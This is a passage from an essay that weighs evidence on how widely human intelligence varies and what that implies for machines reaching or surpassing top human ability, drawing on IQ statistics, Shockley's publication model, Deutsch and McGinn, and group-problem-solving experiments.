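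The fifteenfold gap between these students and the best humans of 1968 does not reflect a fifteenfold difference in intelligence. The students knew from the start that each display contained a correct object and that they had to find it, whereas a monkey has to work out that there is a task. Thomas and Frost's squirrel monkeys needed an average of 970 trials on the easiest version, but they had to get 36 out of 40 right. Bernstein's apes needed 530 to 640 trials, which would put them ahead of the children of 1968 if the two studies were comparable.

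Noble and Thomas's experiment gives a better sign of a real spread, because everyone in it had the same instructions. The ten students who did the hardest version were all at the same university. Half of them learned the rule in fewer than 24 trials, but three had not learned it after 65, when the experimenters ran out of problems. The task took a few minutes, though, and nobody knows whether those three were less able or bored.

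### Why similar brains might perform so differently

If the range is wide, there must be some reason why brains with the same parts differ so much in what they do. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander considers two explanations besides harmful mutations.

Alexander calls one possible explanation "purpose-built hardware." A brain does an enormous amount of calculation to catch a ball, yet most people can't multiply two two-digit numbers in their heads. Alexander compares the brain to a $5,000 gaming computer that a girl's parents have locked so that it runs only the building game Minecraft. She needs a calculator for her homework, so she builds one out of Minecraft blocks, but it manages only a few operations a second, however fast the computer is. Perhaps a bad chess player's brain handles chess in a similarly indirect way, and a master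 has found a way to use more of the brain's capacity. Some masters do describe simply seeing patterns on the board. Children who can multiply ten-digit numbers would be another case, since everyone's brain presumably has the capacity but few people can use it.

This would reconcile the two sides, because human brains could be almost identical in design and total power and still differ by a factor of a hundred in how much of that power they can apply to a particular task. Alexander's own objection is driving, which depends on recognizing objects and moving among them. The brain evolved to do both, so no one should need an emulator to drive. Yet in 2017 he saw a wide gap between the best and worst human drivers, with self-driving cars stuck somewhere in between.

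A reader of the essay proposed a simpler mechanism, in which experts group small pieces into larger ones. A newborn sees patches of light, while an adult sees edges, then shapes, then a circle. Someone who doesn't understand the symbols of physics could shuffle them for billions of years without reproducing Einstein's work, but someone who knows what they stand for finds the next step much more easily. Each layer of grouping multiplies what a mind can handle, so a few extra layers could make one person far more capable than another whose brain is just as fast.

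A memory experiment shows how much grouping can improve performance. Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon (1980) trained an undergraduate who began with an ordinary memory span of seven digits. After about 230 hours of practice, he could repeat 79. He was a runner, and he had learned to store the digits as running times. His span for letters was still about six, so his underlying capacity had hardly changed. If masters and professors get their advantage the same way, a good deal of the human range comes from training and would count as a difference of degree. This doesn't explain why, among people who train equally hard, some form much better groups than others. Alexander pointed out that one person can do far better than another even on abstract puzzles that both fully understand.

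Alexander's other explanation is that humans really do vary as much as they seem to. He imagines a "Zoological IQ" much like the scale in *Superintelligence FAQ*, with a mouse at 10, a chimp at 20, the village idiot at 50, and the average person and Einstein again at 100 and 200. This scale puts the village idiot far above the chimp, as everyone agrees he is, but it also puts Einstein as far above the average person as the average person is above zero. The reason would be that humans are so far beyond other animals that even a small flaw in the best human brain can lower its score by more than a chimp's entire score. Alexander found this shocking, and admitted that his main argument against it was a feeling that it could not possibly be true.

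He uses whales to make this view less shocking. The size difference between two subspecies of blue whale is greater than that between a bacterium and an elephant, because once evolution had produced animals at that scale, more tons were easy to add. Humans might be to intelligence what whales are to size. The closest thing to a measurement of this is the encephalization quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with what would be expected for its body. Mice score 0.5, chimps 2.5 and humans 7.5. Whether these scores support him depends on how they are compared. The step from chimp to human is larger than the step from mouse to chimp in absolute terms (5 points versus 2), but smaller as a ratio (three times versus five times).

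If Alexander is right about the whales, a wide human range gives no reason to expect machines to stop at its upper end. Evolution went from apes to humans quickly, which would mean that intelligence is easy to increase once the basic design exists. He compares intelligence to the hydrogen bomb, which is very hard to invent but easy to enlarge by adding hydrogen. A machine might then take a long time to pass through the human range and continue beyond it at the same pace. He notes that this didn't match the AI of 2017, when every improvement in a chess program or a self-driving car took a lot of work.

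In online discussions in 2022 and 2023, supporters of a wide range revived their case in a different form. They argued that on many tasks the median practitioner is closer to a beginner than to the best in the world. One put the gap between Magnus Carlsen, then the world chess champion, and a median person at 10 to 1,000 times the gap between a median person and a dull one.

The Elo formula gives a rough check on this. If the median person has a beginner's rating of 800 and the champion is rated 2800, the upper gap is 2,000 points. For the lower gap to be a tenth as large, the dull person would have to be rated 600, and the median person would average about 0.76 points a game against him. That is believable, so the low end of the claim may well be right for chess. The high end would require the lower gap to be a thousandth as large, which would put the dull person at 798, practically equal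 to the median person.

Other examples from the same discussions, such as inventing general relativity before 1920 and solving the Millennium Prize Problems (seven famous problems in mathematics), fail for a simpler reason. A median person can't do these things, but a critic replied that people chose them because almost nobody can. Even if all human minds were nearly equal, there would be some problem that only the best of them had solved. Another reply was that the median person has never trained for chess or mathematics. A thousand years ago the median person could not read, and schools changed that without changing the design of the brain.

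### How much better is the best of eight billion?

All the ratios so far compare what people produce. Comparing their abilities directly would be more useful. People often try to do this by dividing one IQ by another, which makes the cleverest person alive about twice as intelligent as the average person.

Unlike weight, IQ has no true zero. An IQ of zero would not mean an absence of intelligence, only a score 100 points below an average that test-makers could have put anywhere. If scores followed a bell-shaped curve, the highest scorer among eight billion people would stand about 6.3 standard deviations above the average. With an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, that is a score of 194.5, or 1.9 times the average. Psychologists also use a scale with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, on which the same person scores 113, or 2.3 times the average. If the average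 were set at zero, there would be no ratio at all. Because the ratio depends on the scale chosen, it can't show how many times more intelligent that person is than average.

The same rank, 6.3 standard deviations above average, is compatible with very different ratios of ability, depending on how large a standard deviation is compared with the average on a scale with a true zero. For men's height it is about 4 percent, so a man 6.3 standard deviations above average would be about 25 percent taller than average. If a standard deviation of mental ability were 50 percent of the average, the best person would be about four times as able as the average one. If ability followed Shockley's curve for publications, with a factor of 2.66 for each standard deviation, the ratio would be in the hundreds.

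The bell curve is also unreliable this far from the middle. It predicts that the tallest man in the world would be about 2.2 meters tall, but Sultan Kösen of Turkey is 2.51 meters tall because a tumor affected his growth hormone. Nobody can rule out that von Neumann was a similar exception, though not because of disease, but IQ tests could not show it because their scores are fitted to the curve.

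The psychologist David Wechsler, who later designed the most widely used IQ tests, looked for capacities that do have a true zero. In *The Range of Human Capacities* (1935), he compared people near the top and bottom of a group of a thousand on measures such as body size, running speed and memory span, excluding cases of disease. He repeatedly found that the higher value was only two or three times the lower one. Nobody has convincingly explained why the ratio is so small or so consistent.

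If intelligence is like that, with a normal distribution and the best in a thousand three times as able as the worst, then a standard deviation is about 16 percent of the average, and the best of eight billion people would be about twice as able as the average person. With Wechsler's lower ratio of two, that person would be about 1.7 times as able as the average. This is the most serious evidence against a wide range, because it comes from measurement rather than impressions or career records. Its weakness is that most of these capacities are simple. Ratios are meaningful only on a scale with a true zero, which memory span has but nobody has found for the ability to do physics.

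### How small advantages multiply

Wechsler's ratio of three and Shockley's ratio of fifty, as measures of how much people differ, are compatible if output depends on several abilities at once. Shockley reasoned that to publish a paper, a scientist has to find a good problem, work on it, recognize a worthwhile result, decide when to stop, write it up well, learn from criticism, send it to a journal and persist with revisions. If the chance of getting through each stage depends on a separate ability, their effects multiply. A scientist who is 50 percent better than a colleague at each of the eight stages will produce 1.5⁸, or about 26, times as many papers. An advantage of only 10 percent at every stage would more than double the output.

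The explanation still works even though hardly anyone is far ahead on all eight abilities at once. Suppose that each ability varies by Wechsler's ratio of three between the best and worst in a thousand, and that the eight are unrelated. On a logarithmic scale, the spread of the product is then √8, or about 2.8, times the spread of a single ability, so the best in a thousand would publish 3^2.8, or about 22, times as much as the worst. If the abilities go together even slightly, with a correlation of 0.1 between each pair, the ratio rises to nearly 60. Shockley's ratio of fifty can therefore arise without exceptional minds. The model also predicts the curve he found, because the logarithm of a product of many factors tends to follow a bell curve.

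The main objection to the evidence of unequal achievement is that output exaggerates ability, especially in work that has many stages. Several of Shockley's eight factors, such as persistence with journals, are not intellectual. Someone who looks at a great scientist's publication record can therefore mistakenly infer a different kind of mind when the scientist is only moderately better than a colleague at a number of ordinary things.

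The objection matters less to anyone who cares about results. If a company builds a machine that is 50 percent better than a professor at each stage of research, the machine will produce 26 times as many papers, and the company's rivals will face that difference in output even though the underlying advantage is modest. In the product model, a narrow range of ability produces a wide range of performance, and people who say "human level" usually mean performance.

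### Problems that open only to the best

Under the product model, the weaker scientist publishes one paper for every 26 of the stronger one's, so he would match the total if he had 26 times as long. For some problems, though, extra time doesn't help. A high jumper who can clear 2.01 meters gets over a two-meter bar, but one whose limit is 1.99 meters, only 1 percent lower, fails no matter how many times he tries.

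Shockley suggested that invention might have this character, because it may depend on how many ideas a scientist can hold in mind at once. Suppose that making a discovery requires thinking of four particular facts at the same moment and noticing that they fit together. A scientist who can hold only three facts will never make the discovery. Raising that capacity by a third, to four, makes it possible, though the scientist can examine only one combination at a time. With room for five facts, there are 5 combinations of four to examine, with six there are 15, and with eight there are 70. Doubling capacity from four to eight, which is well within Wechsler's ratio, therefore raises the chances of discovery seventyfold.

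This gives defenders of a wide range an answer to Wechsler. They can accept all his ratios, agree that Einstein's brain had the same parts as everyone else's, and still maintain that Einstein could do things an ordinary physicist could not. Their brains would differ in degree, but the effects would be structural, because more years of the same effort would not remove the difference. The Putnam zeros fit this view, since students who score nothing are often unable to start the problems rather than slow at them. Kac's remark about magicians fits too, since a mind that holds one more fact than ours might well look like magic to us, even if it worked in exactly the same way.

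A professor-level machine could be below such a threshold. Thousands of copies might work for years without finding a theory comparable to relativity, and then a slightly improved version might find one in a week.

But the example works only if the scientist has to hold all the facts in their head at once. A physicist who can think of only three facts at once can write the fourth on a blackboard, return to it tomorrow, or rely on a colleague who is thinking about it. Scientists can use these aids, unlike a high jumper, who is not allowed a ladder. Nobody has shown that any important discovery required holding more ideas at once than an able physicist with paper could manage, and the threshold reply is only as strong as the case that such discoveries exist.

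## The view that time, tools and numbers can make up for ability

Some people think that any human mind can understand anything another mind can. On this view, someone without Einstein's quickness or memory can compensate with more years, better tools or more colleagues. If this is right, the best humans and any possible machine differ from other people only in degree.

The physicist David Deutsch makes the best-known case for this view in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). The online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* reproduces the main passage, a reply to the astrophysicist Martin Rees. Rees had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch answers that if we only lack speed or memory, computers can supply both, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. He calls the belief that we would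 still fail to understand some things with unlimited speed and memory "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural," because it implies that part of the world has no explanation we could ever reach.

Deutsch concludes that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that has an explanation. The idea resembles the universality of computers. An adding machine does one job, but a general-purpose computer can run any program if it has enough memory, and no computer can be more general than that. Deutsch thinks humans made a similar jump to universality. He guesses that a true AI would also be a universal explainer, with no kind of understanding that people lack.

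In the podcast interview *David Deutsch*, Dwarkesh Patel asked whether this view applies to everyone. He cited a literacy survey in which more than a fifth of Americans scored at the lowest level, meaning they can't find the expiry date on a driver's license. Deutsch said that such people could learn quantum computing unless they had brain damage. He blamed their "software," meaning the ideas and interests they had acquired, and compared them to a man who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn. He was sure that something affecting 24 percent of the population could not be a hardware problem.

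That is a poor argument, because short-sightedness affects at least as many people, yet it is a fault in the eye. The comparison with Mandarin is also weak. We know the man could learn Mandarin because ordinary people learn it all the time, whereas nobody has taught quantum computing to a whole population.

### Computable and feasible

A simpler argument, which needs no theory of explanation, relies on the fact that a person with enough paper and time can carry out any computation that a computer can. This follows from Alan Turing's work in 1936. If a better mind is a program, a person could run it too, so the better mind's only advantages would be speed and memory.

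This is true of what people can compute in principle, but much of that is not feasible in practice. Suppose a lock has a row of switches, each either up or down, and only one setting opens it. Each extra switch doubles the number of settings. A person who tries one setting a second without sleeping needs up to 12 days for 20 switches, 34 years for 30 and about 35,000 years for 40. Sixty switches could take 37 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe.

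Tools and numbers help enormously with the 60-switch lock. A computer that tries a billion settings a second would finish in 37 years, and eight billion people sharing the work would finish in under five. But with 100 switches, the computer would need about 40 trillion years and the eight billion people would need five trillion.

Suppose someone notices that each switch clicks faintly when it is in the right position. She can then set the switches one at a time and open the 100-switch lock in at most 100 tries. A better mind might have this kind of advantage, seeing how to avoid the search. Someone who missed the click could not make up for it with any practical increase in speed.

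Deutsch accepts that time sets limits. He told Patel that the age of the universe would not be long enough for us to solve some versions of the traveling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities. This is consistent with his argument about what is possible in principle, but time limits matter a great deal to a company that wants to know whether a hundred professors can replace one Einstein.

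The lock example also shows where Deutsch's view is right. Once the woman tells other people about the click, they can all open locks like this one. Understanding a discovery usually takes far less ability than making it, so universality is more plausible as a claim about understanding than about discovery.

### Following a procedure without understanding it

A person can carry out a program without understanding what it does. One participant in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* gave the example of the Ackermann function, which has short rules but produces gigantic numbers. With an endless notebook and unlimited time, he could work out one of its larger values, but doing so would not help him understand the result.

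Another participant cited the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, a 1980 thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written rules for answering questions in Chinese. The answers may be perfect, but the person still doesn't understand a word. The participant added that in kindergarten he could have learned to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic, but he would have had no idea why he was doing it and could not have worked out a step he had forgotten.

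A defender of Deutsch objected that Deutsch does not equate understanding with computing. This is correct, but it means that Turing's result supports only part of Deutsch's position. The result shows that a brain with enough extra memory could run the program of a better mind. It does not show that humans can explain everything, which Deutsch's position also requires.

Deutsch proposes making up for missing hardware by connecting more of it directly to the brain. If someone were born without the part of the brain that produces mathematical insight, a device that sent the same signals to the remaining neurons could replace it. The person would then be thinking with the device, unlike the man in Searle's room, who only follows its rules. One participant agreed that his future self might come to understand anything in this way, but doubted that this future self could explain everything to his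 present self. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses Deutsch's argument to show that existing people have no limits, because a person with a large enough addition to their brain may have become the better mind.

### McGinn's cognitive closure

The philosopher Colin McGinn thinks that human minds probably do have such limits. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), he calls a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to understand that theory. A monkey's mind is presumably closed to the idea of an electron, and more time would not help it. McGinn sees no guarantee that humans can solve every problem they can recognize.

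McGinn illustrates this with an imaginary mind that can form ideas only by copying what it perceives. It could never think of an atom, because it could never perceive one. It might notice that solids melt and wonder why, but it would never find out. McGinn believes that we are in this position with consciousness. He thinks some natural property of the brain must explain it, but argues that we can't discover that property through introspection or by studying the brain. He suspects that we may be more like five-year-olds trying to understand relativity than like scientists waiting for an "Einstein-like genius."

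Deutsch would probably answer that an explanation forever beyond human reach is no better than a myth about gods. The monkey example is a good reply, because electrons are not supernatural just because monkeys can't grasp them. Deutsch therefore has to claim, and does, that humans crossed a line that monkeys did not. Nobody can check this claim by looking for a counterexample because, as one participant in the online discussion noted, a human couldn't think of something that humans can't think of.

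Many of the five-year-olds could understand relativity fifteen years later. This seems to favor Deutsch, but their brains also grow in that time, so it isn't clear how much of the change comes from learning.

Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, defend human reach with a better argument, that people can have an accurate theory without grasping it intuitively. Mathematicians can work out how many corners and edges a four-dimensional cube has, even if they can't picture one. Physicists use quantum mechanics to make extremely accurate predictions, but Richard Feynman said that nobody understood it. McGinn relies partly on how baffling consciousness seems, and Boudry and colleagues reply that a correct theory of it might be baffling too. Vlerick and Boudry had already made this argument against him in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017).

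Boudry and colleagues also imagine alien scientists who visited Earth 40,000 years ago and might have concluded that brains adapted to slow speeds and weak gravity could never understand curved spacetime. Humans have since come to understand it with much the same brains, by inventing mathematics and instruments and building on earlier generations' work. Boudry and colleagues therefore say that anyone who declares a problem permanently beyond us has to show that no possible combination of tools and colleagues would help.

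Nobody could show that some combination of time, tools and numbers will always help, or that sometimes none will. Boudry and colleagues admit that scientific progress might one day stop, but they think it more likely to get slower and more expensive. Ability would still matter then, because an ordinary physicist might need three lifetimes to make the progress that Einstein could make in ten years.

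McGinn applies closure to types of mind, so an average person and Einstein could be closed to exactly the same theories. His thesis therefore doesn't support the idea that genius lies far from ordinary ability. A machine that forms concepts differently might be able to grasp theories that neither of them could.

### Holding more in mind at once

Even if no idea is permanently beyond human understanding, a larger working memory could let one person do what another in practice cannot, such as make a discovery that requires thinking of four facts together. A person can write the facts down but still has to think of them together to make the discovery.

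Suppose a researcher has 1,000 facts on cards, and a discovery requires noticing that two of them fit together. There are 499,500 pairs. If she considers one pair a minute for 2,000 hours a year, she will check them all in about four years. If three facts have to fit together, there are 166 million combinations, and checking them at the same rate would take almost 1,400 years. With four facts, it would take about 345,000 years. Someone who could keep all the cards in mind and see every fit at once wouldn't need to search. The two people differ only in how much they can hold in mind, but when a discovery depends on combining enough facts, that difference determines whether each can make it in a lifetime.

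Real researchers guess which facts are relevant instead of going through them at random, and a new concept can combine several facts into one. Riegler (1998), in *The end of science*, calls the reasoning that machines do for scientists "externalized deductions" and says that the limits of short-term memory do not apply to it. A computer could compare all 166 million triples in moments if someone could tell it what counts as a fit. 1,400 researchers could also share the work and finish in a year, if they would all recognize the right triple.

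### Kasparov against the World

Experiments with groups are a more practical way to test whether many ordinary minds can replace an exceptional one. The most famous is a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, played over the internet against the World Team, which anyone could join by voting on its moves. The team had a day to choose each move. Microsoft, the sponsor, said that more than 5,000 people voted on a typical move and about 50,000 voted at least once.

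Michael Nielsen explains in *Kasparov versus the World* how the team organized itself. Microsoft had appointed four strong teenage players as advisers. One of them, fifteen-year-old Irina Krush, collected the best ideas from the team's forum and from other experts in a public tree of possible moves and replies. Between moves 10 and 50, the team always played the move she recommended. Kasparov won after 62 moves, but he said the game had taken more energy than any other in his career and he often couldn't tell who was winning.

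Nielsen concludes that large groups can solve creative problems far beyond the ability of any one member. A chess player who commented on the essay gave most of the credit to a few experts. He put Krush 300 to 400 rating points below Kasparov, and Alexander Khalifman, a grandmaster who sent her ideas, about 150 below. By the Elo formula, in a hundred ordinary games against Kasparov, Krush alone should score 9 to 15 points and Khalifman about 30.

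The commenter also thought that a day per move took away much of Kasparov's usual advantage. Kasparov could calculate further in his head than anyone else, but the World Team could move pieces on a real board and look up openings in books. The commenter said he struggled at this pace to beat people rated 1,000 points below him, whom he could normally beat blindfolded. This is good evidence that time and tools can replace some kinds of ability.

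How much the thousands of voters contributed is less clear. A typical position has about 30 legal moves. If half the voters choose at random and the rest divide evenly between two sensible moves, each sensible move gets more than 25 percent of the vote, while no bad move gets more than about 2 percent. Voting is therefore good at removing random mistakes, but somebody has to think of the good move first. Organization probably mattered too, since the former champion Anatoly Karpov had easily beaten an earlier World Team that was less well coordinated. But Kasparov's opponents lost, and a single game in which both sides used computers can't show how much the crowd added.

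### The Polymath projects

In 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers invited readers of his blog to look for a new proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem. Roughly, the theorem is that on a tic-tac-toe board with enough dimensions, you can't fill a fixed fraction of the squares without completing a line. Gowers asked people to post small ideas as they had them, even bad ones. After 37 days, 27 people had written about 800 comments and the group had its proof. He called the experiment Polymath, and other projects followed.

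In one Polymath project, collaborators greatly improved a result about prime numbers, but the decisive new methods came from individuals. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, a little-known lecturer who had worked alone, proved that there are infinitely many pairs of primes no more than 70 million apart. Within a few months, Polymath had reduced the 70 million to 4,680. James Maynard, who had recently finished his doctorate, then found a different method that brought it down to 600, and Terence Tao independently found much the same method. A second stage of the project used this method to reach 246.

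Another Polymath project failed to solve a problem that Paul Erdős had posed about sequences of plus and minus ones. Tao solved it in 2015 using a simplification the project had found, after a comment on his blog alerted him to a connection with his recent work. The group helped an exceptional mathematician but did not replace him. The projects are also a poor test of what ordinary people can do together, because two of the most active participants in the first project were Gowers and Tao, who both have the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics.

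### What makes a group intelligent

Psychologist Anita Woolley and colleagues (2010) gave teams of two to five ordinary people puzzles, brainstorming, negotiation and other tasks. Teams that did well on one task tended to do well on others, so the researchers proposed a general factor for groups, similar to *g* for individuals. The members' average intelligence and the intelligence of the smartest member each predicted this factor only weakly. Teams did better when their members took turns speaking and were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes.

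Other researchers have disputed this evidence that good organization can replace talent. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta (2017) ran three studies with 312 people and found that members' IQs accounted for about 80 percent of the differences between groups, and that taking turns made no difference. Christoph Riedl and colleagues (2021), including Woolley, then combined data from 22 studies of 1,356 groups. They again found a general factor, and concluded that how a group worked together predicted that factor better than its members' individual skill did.

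The disagreement is about why some groups beat others, and neither side compared a group of average people with one exceptional person. Patrick Laughlin and colleagues (2006) came closer to that comparison by giving people a code in which ten letters stood for ten digits. Groups of three needed fewer attempts to crack it than the best of three people working separately. Groups of four and five also beat the best of the same number of individuals, but they did no better than groups of three.

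### Problems that people see only in part

Most large projects are too big for anyone to see as a whole, so it matters whether people can solve a problem when each has only a piece. Harold Leavitt (1951) gave each of five people a card with symbols on it and asked them to find the one symbol on all five cards. They could communicate only by written notes, and only with the people he allowed. Groups in every arrangement could solve the problem, but those in which everyone wrote to one central person were faster than those arranged in a circle. The task was easy to divide, because everybody knew what information to send.

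Groups do much worse when they have to work out which information matters. In a hidden-profile experiment, a group chooses between options such as job candidates. The experimenter gives everyone the facts that favor a worse candidate, but splits the facts that favor the best one among the members, who don't know how important their own facts are. Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod (2012) analyzed 65 such studies. Groups mostly discussed what everyone already knew, and were about eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had the full information.

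Ought, a research organization interested in dividing up thinking, tried a stricter version in 2020. It wrote short arguments for true and false claims about film reviews, then showed each participant one step of an argument without the review or the other steps. Participants caught some false claims by spotting an implausible step. But they disagreed so often about which steps were valid that Ought considered the method unreliable even for arguments with only a few steps.

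These experiments used simple problems and people with little practice at working together, so they probably underestimate what an experienced research group could do. They still show that adding people doesn't remove the need for someone who knows how to divide the problem and someone who can recognize which pieces belong together, as the researcher with 1,000 cards needed to do.

### A thousand Einsteins or ten thousand average scientists

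In an online discussion about the limits of intelligence, one participant asked another whether 1,000 Einsteins or 10,000 average scientists would contribute more to science. The first was 90 percent confident that the Einsteins would contribute more in theoretical physics, but only 60 percent confident for chemistry. The other, who thought the best human minds were already close to the brain's limit, roughly agreed.

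Anyone who chooses the Einsteins must believe that one of them is worth more than ten average scientists. The man who asked the question also thought that 100 Einsteins and 500 scientists at the 96th percentile would beat 1,000 scientists at the 96th percentile, which makes an Einstein worth more than five of those scientists. Both men were guessing, but they gave similar answers despite their different views of genius. Their ratios are small compared with the fiftyfold differences that Shockley found in publication rates.

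The gap between physics and chemistry is plausible, because chemistry has more work that can be divided among people than theoretical physics does. A chemist may need to make and test hundreds of compounds, and ten people can test more of them than one person can.

The other participant argued that fame exaggerates the difference between scientists, because whoever makes a discovery first takes most of the credit. *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers*, another online essay, similarly claims that people give single geniuses too much credit for scientific progress. The participant also pointed out that about 100 billion humans have lived. If a human mind ten times better than von Neumann's were possible, he would expect a few to have appeared by now, and he saw no sign of one. This is some evidence of a ceiling for human brains, though not for machines, but most of those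 100 billion people never had the chance to study mathematics.

### An economic model of genius

Asking how many average scientists equal one Einstein makes sense only if enough average scientists can together do the work of an Einstein. *Genius on Demand* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) describes a world in which they can't. In this world, questions are points on a line, and the answer at one point is known. Nearby questions have similar answers, but the answers drift apart at random as the distance between the questions grows.

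Routine workers in the model apply existing knowledge, so their best guess for any question is the known answer. The expected squared error of this guess equals the distance *d* from the known point. If *q* is the largest error that still leaves a guess worth using, then

value of a routine worker's answer = 1 − *d*/*q*, or zero if *d* is greater than *q*

A genius works out the exact answer, at a cost that rises with the square of the distance:

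value of a genius's answer = 1 − η*d*²

where η (eta) measures how costly it is to create new knowledge. Suppose *q* is 0.2 and η is 2. At a distance of 0.1, a routine worker's answer is worth 0.5 and a genius's 0.98. At 0.2, the routine worker's is worth nothing and the genius's is still worth 0.92. At 0.5, the genius's is worth 0.5.

With these numbers, a manager who has only a few geniuses should send them to questions at a distance of about 0.2, where their advantage is greatest. Geniuses would be wasted on questions that routine workers can answer well, and the most remote questions take them too much effort. Extra routine workers can't help with questions beyond 0.2. They all know the same things and make the same guess, so averaging a thousand of their answers is no better than asking one of them.

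Agrawal and colleagues then add an unlimited supply of AI geniuses that are at best as efficient as human ones. If the AI's cost parameter is 4 instead of 2, its answers are worth 0.96 at a distance of 0.1 and nothing at 0.5. In the long run the AI geniuses replace all the routine workers, because they give better answers at every distance within 0.2. This happens whenever the AI's cost parameter is at most 1/*q*², which is 25 here. The human geniuses move to the most remote questions, where their advantage over the AI is largest.

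The model shows how a shortage of geniuses could persist however many competent workers there are, but it is not evidence that this happens. Agrawal and colleagues assume that routine workers can only apply what is known, and that a genius's answers do not add to what is known. If each answer became a new known point, routine workers could handle the questions around it, and a few geniuses could make it possible for routine workers to answer every question on the line. That is closer to what happened after Zhang's proof.

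### An expert that runs fast and in many copies

Suppose the company with the professor-level machine runs 10,000 copies, each fifty times as fast as a professor. The company then gets half a million professor-years of thought every year. If time and numbers can make up for ability, this system could outperform any human physicist even though none of its copies thinks better than a professor. In Bostrom's terms, it would be a speed and collective superintelligence, but not a quality superintelligence.

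Speed and numbers help with different parts of the work. If a tenth of a project consists of steps that must be done in sequence, even 10,000 copies working at human speed could finish it at most ten times as fast as one. Running each copy fifty times faster would also shorten the sequential steps that consist of thinking, but it would not shorten a year's wait for a telescope to collect data.

The copies also need to differ from one another. Suppose a professor has one chance in 1,000 of solving a problem in a year. If a thousand such professors try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. If a thousand copies of one machine all make the same mistakes, like the routine workers who all make the same guess, their combined chance is still about one in 1,000.

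Copies could, however, avoid some of the problems of human groups. AI Impacts notes that nobody can easily separate a person into mental modules, which limits how far human organizations resemble digital minds. Engineers could divide a program more freely and let every copy read everything the others have found. Sharing findings this way would remove one cause of failure in the hidden-profile experiments, though the copies would still have to recognize which facts mattered.

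The system would therefore have its best chance of surpassing top humans on problems where it can try many ideas and check them quickly, such as searching for a proof that a computer can verify. If a problem instead needs an idea that no copy has any chance of finding, half a million years of a professor's work will achieve no more than one year would, even though the system would be more productive overall than any physicist in history.

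## The view that minds cannot be ranked on one scale

Yudkowsky and Hofstadter disagreed about where Einstein belongs on a scale of intelligence, but both assumed that a single scale exists. Some philosophers and writers reject that assumption. They think intelligence is a collection of separate abilities with no natural way to combine them into one score, so nobody can say how far a professor-level machine is from Einstein without specifying which ability is being compared.

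In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) argues that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. He knows of no evidence for ranking animals as different as an octopus, a parrot and a gorilla in any particular order of intelligence. By his account, a squirrel can remember the exact locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person could do, although its mind is dimmer than ours in other ways.

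Kelly also predicts that no single machine will do everything better than we do, because engineers always have to give up some of one quality to get more of another. Such trade-offs prevent a machine from being the best possible at every task, but they don't stop it from beating a human at all of them. A modern phone is full of compromises, yet it is a better calculator, clock and games machine than a home computer from 1982.

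### What is wrong with "human level"

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel made a more careful case in February 2026 against the "linear model" of intelligence. In this model, all intelligent beings can be ranked, at least roughly, from less to more intelligent, and AI climbs from narrow skills through human level to superintelligence. They point out that forecasts of exponential growth in intelligence also depend on this model, because a graph of that growth needs a measure of intelligence on its vertical axis.

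They call "human level" a shifting, vague and arguably unprincipled standard. For example, people once regarded chess as a pinnacle of human intellect, then stopped counting it when machines mastered it. The shifting is the least serious of the three complaints, since anyone could fix a standard in advance and keep to it.

The vagueness is harder to fix. To give a system an overall score, someone would have to list every kind of mental task, decide how much each matters, measure the system on all of them and combine the results. One list and set of weights might produce a score of 3.56, but another, just as plausible, would produce a very different score.

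Using humans as the standard for general intelligence is arguably unprincipled because it favors whatever our species does well. Apes presumably have general intelligence even though they are bad at spelling, so they could be the standard instead. Humans learn language easily, but they struggle with abstract logic, read slowly and can keep very little in mind at once. A standard written by another species might give these weaknesses much more weight.

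Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that general intelligence is a single thing in nature that scientists could measure. Recognizing the objects in a cluttered room takes extremely complex processing, but they see no clear reason to treat it as the same capacity that solves word puzzles. But leaving vision out of general intelligence would exclude a large part of what human brains do.

Some proponents of this view propose treating intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. Intelligence is more general when it covers more goals and more environments, but no finite being succeeds in all of them. Almost all human plans would fail in the deep sea, for example. There are an enormous number of possible goals and environments, and these proponents argue that nobody can count or weight them without making arbitrary choices.

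### How weights change a ranking

Suppose two systems take tests on four research tasks, each scored out of 100.

| Task | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | 90 | 60 |
| Recalling facts | 90 | 60 |
| Planning experiments | 50 | 80 |
| Reading diagrams | 30 | 80 |

If all four tasks count equally, B wins 70 to 65. If theorems and facts count twice as much as the other two, A wins about 73 to 67. A overtakes B when theorems and facts together make up more than four-sevenths (about 57 percent) of the total weight.

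Equal weights are no more neutral than any others, because they depend on how someone divides up the tasks. If the test-makers split "recalling facts" into separate tests of facts about science, history and law, and each system gets its old recall score on all three, A again wins by 73 to 67 when the six tasks are weighted equally, although neither system has changed.

The same difficulty affects comparisons between the best humans. Wigner thought von Neumann had the quicker mind and Einstein the more original one, so which of them ranks higher depends on how one weighs originality against speed.

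Some comparisons don't depend on weights, though. If System C scores 95, 95, 85 and 85, it beats both A and B on every task, so it ranks higher under any weights. Good's ultraintelligent machine would outrank humans in the same way. "Smarter than humans" therefore has at least one clear meaning, and Kelly goes too far in calling it meaningless.

C scores higher than B whatever the weights, but the size of its lead depends on them. C beats B by 35 points on theorems and facts but by only 5 on experiments and diagrams, so its overall lead could be anything from 5 to 35 points.

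Winning on every task also gets harder as the list grows. If two systems are equally good overall and their results on different tasks are unrelated, the chance that one or the other wins all four tasks is one in eight. With 18 tasks, it is one in 131,072. The chance of a clean sweep therefore depends heavily on whether abilities tend to rise and fall together.

### Strange intelligence and savant systems

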